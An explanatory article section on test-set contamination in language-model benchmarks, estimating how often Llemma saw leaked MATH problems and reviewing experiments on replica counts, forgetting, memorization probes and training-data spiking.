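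They applied four rules to 13 benchmarks and seven models: four from the Llama 1 family and three from Pythia, a family of open research models. On MATH, they found a significant gain with only one rule, which scores each item by its longest single match with the training data instead of adding up scattered matches. Even with this rule, they found a gain for only three of the Llama 1 models and none of the Pythia models.

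For nearly every benchmark, requiring matches longer than 8 tokens left out items that showed a gain. The best cutoffs for MATH flagged a problem when roughly a fifth of its tokens were in one continuous match. In a 60-token problem, that is about 12 tokens, far fewer than the 30 that the Llemma search required. By this standard, many of the problems for which the Llemma search found no match could count as contaminated.

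But ConTAM's reasoning is close to circular. It treats flagged items that show no gain as false alarms, so, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show that contamination has no effect. Trying many rules and cutoffs also makes it easier to find a gain by chance, and short matches may pick out problems that are easy because their phrasing is common. The Llemma paper repeats its check with 20-grams, but this doesn't settle the matter because the paper gives no comparison for matches as short as 8 or 12 tokens.

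Larger models gained more from the flagged items in about half of the combinations of benchmark and model family, including Llama 1 on MATH. Smaller models often gained more where the large ones already scored highly, probably because the large ones had less room to improve. Llemma had plenty of room to improve on MATH, where it got three quarters of the problems wrong, and the 33-billion-parameter Llama 1 model, which is about the same size as Llemma, was one of the three that showed a gain.

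## What the size of the effect depends on

Nobody controlled which test problems leaked into Llemma's training data, how often they appeared, or whether they came with answers. Researchers who plant test problems in training data can vary these factors one at a time. Their experiments show that the effect of a leaked problem on a model's accuracy can range from almost none to very large.

### The number of copies

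In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest thing to a controlled version of the Llemma check. They trained language models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 complete copies of the MATH test set, including the official solutions. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, and each trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or about 6.9 billion tokens for the largest.

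With up to 10 copies of the test set in their training data, the models scored about as badly on MATH as models that had never trained on it. Near 100 copies, accuracy jumped almost to its maximum. The test set contains about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of the largest model's training data and about a fifth of the smallest model's.

Fewer copies still changed the models' probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues measured each model's loss on the official solutions, which is the average of −log *p* over the tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. From the clean models, they estimated that no amount of computing power would bring this loss below 3.594 without contamination. With one copy, nearly all the models got below that limit. The limit is extrapolated from five small models, so its exact value means little, but one copy clearly made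 the solutions more probable, although it did not make the models' answers correct.

The gains at high doses came entirely from memorization. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, no model scored above 0.04%, even after 316 replicas.

Why does it take so many copies? To reproduce a solution of *T* tokens, a model has to get every token right, so its chance of success is the product of the individual probabilities. At 99% per token, a 200-token solution comes out whole only 13% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at token *t* of a memorized solution roughly follows

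loss at token *t* ≈ *E* + *A* × *t*^(−α).

If *E* is above zero, the chance of finishing a solution shrinks exponentially with its length. With enough replicas, *E* falls to about zero and α rises above 1. The model's predictions then become more certain over the course of a solution, quickly enough for it to finish one of any length.

Random sampling makes it harder for a model to reproduce memorized text. In heavily contaminated models, accuracy fell by a factor of up to 40 when the researchers drew tokens at random according to their probabilities (a temperature of 1) instead of always taking the most probable one. Llemma scored 25.0% on MATH by always taking the most probable token, so random sampling can't have hidden any memorization.

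### How often Llemma met a leaked problem

The published details of Llemma's training allow a rough estimate of its exposure to the test problems. With the 2:4:1 data mix, web pages supplied 95% × 4/7, or about 54%, of the training tokens. OpenWebMath holds 15 billion tokens, and each matched problem had about two matching pages.

| | 34B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 50 billion | 168 to 200 billion |
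| Tokens from OpenWebMath | 27 billion | 91 to 109 billion |
| Passes over OpenWebMath | 1.8 | 6.1 to 7.2 |
| Average encounters with a matched problem | 3.7 | 12 to 15 |
| Encounters with a correct answer on the page | 1.9 | 6 to 7 |

The smaller model has a range because the paper is inconsistent about how many tokens the model was trained on. It gives a total of 200 billion, but also reports that training stopped after 42,000 steps of 4 million tokens each, which is 168 billion. The last row assumes that half of the matching pages gave the right answer, as the authors found when they inspected matches by hand.

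By these figures, the larger model was trained on a typical leaked problem about four times and on its answer about twice. These counts are well within the range where Schaeffer and colleagues found no gain. Llemma's pages also gave the model less to learn from than a replica would, because they seldom contained the official solution.

But models this small are an imperfect guide to Llemma, which has 100 times as many parameters as the largest of them. They could solve almost no MATH problems without contamination, so the experiment measures recall in models with little ability to work out the answers. A model that already knows some mathematics might need to remember only a hint, such as which method to try, and might learn that from far fewer replicas. Larger models also memorize more from the same exposure. The jump near 100 replicas could therefore occur at a much lower number in a model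 with 34 billion parameters, but nobody has measured this.

### Model size and forgetting

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, tested somewhat larger models on a different kind of question. They planted items from seven benchmarks, including HellaSwag and PiQA, where the model only has to rank a few given answers. These are the accuracies of models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter:

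| Model size | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350M | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774M | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6B | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Four copies added 6 points for the smallest model and almost 16 for the largest, while 10 copies of MATH added almost nothing in models of similar size. This is good evidence that leaked answers help more when a model chooses an answer than when it has to write one out, as the differences between benchmarks in Meta's Llama 3 analysis suggested. The gap between the smallest and largest models is also a reason not to assume that Llemma would behave like a 344-million-parameter model.

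Bordt and colleagues then tested how long the benefit lasts. They inserted questions early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model, then continued training on new text. After about 12 billion more tokens, the model was no more accurate on the inserted questions than on others, even when an inserted question had appeared 144 times. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, four copies of each question raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points, and 25,000 further training steps removed 87% of that gain.

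The same explanation may not apply to the Llemma result, because the conditions were different. The larger Llemma model trained for only 12,000 steps, and in the OLMo models, the amount of text needed for forgetting grew roughly in proportion to model size between the 1-billion-parameter version and OLMo-7B. Llemma also trained on its web pages almost twice. In the smaller models, Bordt and colleagues found that questions spread evenly through training left the strongest effect, and that forgetting stalled when they kept reusing the same text instead of adding new text.

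One cause of forgetting is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. After *n* steps, the share of an early update that survives is the product of (1 − γλ) over those steps, where γ is the learning rate and λ the decay setting. Llemma's learning rate peaked at 0.00005. If its λ was 0.1, a common choice, weight decay removed at most about 6% of the earliest update. Forgetting can be faster than weight decay alone would make it, and it was in these experiments, but the small number of encounters still explains Llemma's result better than forgetting does. Forgetting matters more for anything that leaked into the Llama 2 data, since Code Llama's long training on code came after that.

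### Whether the model needs to remember the answer

A model can get a MATH problem right without remembering anything. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) removed that possibility by using 2,048 tasks in which a model completes a database query or a Python program by choosing one of four values. The correct value is privately paired with a code shown in the task, and nothing in the task reveals which value is correct. A model that has never trained on the pairing can only guess, which gives 25% accuracy.

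Singh fine-tuned two copies of each model, each on the pairings for a different half of the tasks. For every task, one copy was therefore trained on the answer and the other wasn't, which removes the differences in difficulty that complicate the Llemma comparison.

| Model | Task | Without exposure | With exposure | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Database query | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 |
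| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database query | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 |

The gains lasted when Singh reworded the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points) and when he changed the structure of the database or program around them (2.8 to 5.6 points). So the collapse on reworded MATH problems doesn't happen on every task. A model that has learned a pairing can use it in a new sentence, but one that has memorized a long string may fail when the string changes.

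These gains are small given that each pairing appeared 64 times in training, 32 times in each of two formats. If a model answers correctly on the pairings it memorized and guesses on the rest, the gains imply that it memorized between 4% and 14% of them. Singh reduced the fine-tuning to between 28% and 44% strength, so the size of the gains depends partly on that choice.

The result doesn't translate directly to competition problems. In LeakScale, memory is the only route to the right answer, while on MATH it helps only on problems that the model would otherwise get wrong:

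gain = (share of answers recalled) × (share the model would otherwise miss).

Without memorization, Llemma would miss about 94% of Level 5 problems, so recalling answers could have raised its accuracy on the Level 5 hits substantially. Its accuracy on those hits was 6%, so it rarely recalled the answer, even though about half of the matching pages contained it.

### Other models and later training

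Some newer models have clearly memorized MATH problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first part of each MATH-500 problem and counted how often the models completed the rest exactly. For comparison, they used a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen2.5 models.

| Model | MATH-500, first 80% given | First 60% given | First 40% given | LiveMathBench, first 60% given |
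|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.2% | 21.2% | 8.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Given only 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also reached the right answer 53.6% of the time, against 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. It very likely trained on the problems, probably many times, but Alibaba hasn't published the data that would show how often. A model that has memorized the missing words can still solve the problem in the normal way, and Qwen2.5 usually wrote out a coherent solution, so this result doesn't mean that half of its MATH score is false.

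Wu and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that makes rewarded answers more probable. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, while Llama 3.1 8B didn't. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave Qwen steady gains. The researchers conclude that random rewards had brought out memorized answers. But part of the improvement came from the model learning to handle the test's chat format, and without that format it scored much better from the start. The new problems were also long arithmetic expressions, which differ from competition problems in more than novelty. Even so, a base model like Llemma could have memorized answers that raise its score only after further training.

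*Benchleaking* is a recent word for test items getting into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a stricter test on four base models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question and the reference answer without having either in its input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 80.1% of GSM8K in this way, and the other three models recited between 0.8% and 5.1%. None of the four recited any MATH-500 problems.

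That zero is weaker evidence than it looks. ERNIE often wrote out test items in their original order, which suggests it had trained on the test file itself. Problems scattered across forum pages, like those in Llemma's data, would not give a model that order to follow. The rule also doesn't count close matches. HumanEval+ has the same programming tasks as HumanEval, with more thorough checks. ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval but only 6.1% of HumanEval+, because a match had to include the exact reference program.

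The researchers also calculate an "Anti-Hack" score, which counts every recited item as wrong. ERNIE's GSM8K score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. The lower score is a floor because it assumes that the model would have failed every item it could recite, although correct answers to items that leaked without being recited still count. The 74-point drop therefore doesn't estimate the effect of contamination. The published figures imply that ERNIE answered about 92% of the recited problems correctly and about 86% of the others. If the others were equally hard and hadn't leaked, contamination would have added about 5 points to the score. Some of them probably had leaked, so the true figure could be higher, but a model this capable can solve most grade-school problems without having seen them, as the GSM1k results also suggest.

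Another probe seems to contradict the zero for MATH. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) used the CoDeC method, which flags a problem if showing the model other problems from the same dataset makes that problem's text less probable. The idea is that examples help the model predict unfamiliar text but disrupt its recall of memorized text. CoDeC flagged 45.9% of MATH for Qwen3-4B and 70.8% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct. They infer that the models can solve much of the test set from recall alone.

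The figures don't support that. CoDeC detects a shift in probability, and in Schaeffer's models, probabilities moved a long way before any answer came out right. CoDeC also flagged 14.9% of MATH for Pythia-1.4B, whose training data is older than the benchmark, so some flags are false alarms or come from older contest pages. The CoDeC team used about 10,000 MATH problems, which must include many from the official training set, and developers may use those freely. The two probes tested different models for different things, so both results can be right.

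### An experiment that would settle it

The best way to learn how leaked problems affect a score is for a developer to add randomly chosen test problems to the training data. The leaked problems are then no harder or easier on average than the rest, and the developer knows how many copies of each it added.

*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the Hubble models, which come in pairs. The two models in a pair were trained identically, except that one model's data also contained test items from five benchmarks. Each item was inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. The largest models have 8 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. None of the five benchmarks is mathematical, so the pairs don't show whether contamination raised accuracy on MATH, but the same design would work for MATH.

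Wei and colleagues propose that developers routinely "spike" their training data with a few test items in this way and use them to correct the published score. The spiked items show how the model's probabilities look when it has memorized something. From them one can estimate, for every other item, the probability *m* that it leaked. A second model estimates the chance *c* that a clean model would have answered it correctly. The corrected score is then the average over all items of

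*m* × *c* + (1 − *m*) × *y*,

where *y* is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Items that probably leaked count at their estimated clean accuracy, and the others count as they stand.

Ten spiked items were enough to calibrate the simpler estimates of *m*, but these estimates worked well only for heavy contamination. They separated leaked items from clean ones almost perfectly when the leaked items had 64 or 256 copies, and did little better than guessing when they had a single copy. Llemma encountered each problem only a few times, which is much closer to the single-copy case. For exposure that light, comparing planted and unplanted items directly is more useful than the correction.

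To apply the experiment to Llemma, researchers could plant a random half of the 5,000 MATH test problems in the training data and leave out the other half. At the model's 25% accuracy, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.4 points, compared with almost 4 for the original 370 hits. Comparing the results with a second model trained without any of the planted problems would also detect any gains that spread to the unplanted half, as in the experiments with semantic duplicates. Deleting the 717 matching pages and training again would take fewer resources. The original training took about 47,000 A100 hours for the larger model and 23,000 for the smaller.

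For most models, outsiders can't check for overlap between test problems and training data, because they don't know what was in the training data. When *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* surveyed 30 developers' main models in 2024, only nine came with open training data or published overlap figures. It proposes that anyone who reports a score on a public test should also publish one or the other, much as statisticians report confidence intervals. It cites the case of GPT-4. OpenAI had reported no contamination, but the model then solved ten out of ten older programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and none of the more recent ones.

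An overlap figure is not enough on its own, though. In *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024) compiled a public database of contamination reports that counts any overlap above zero as contamination. It lists Proof-Pile-2 as contaminated with both MATH and GSM8K, although the Llemma search found 348 MATH problems and two GSM8K problems. Developers who publish overlap figures could add the comparison made for Llemma with almost no extra work.
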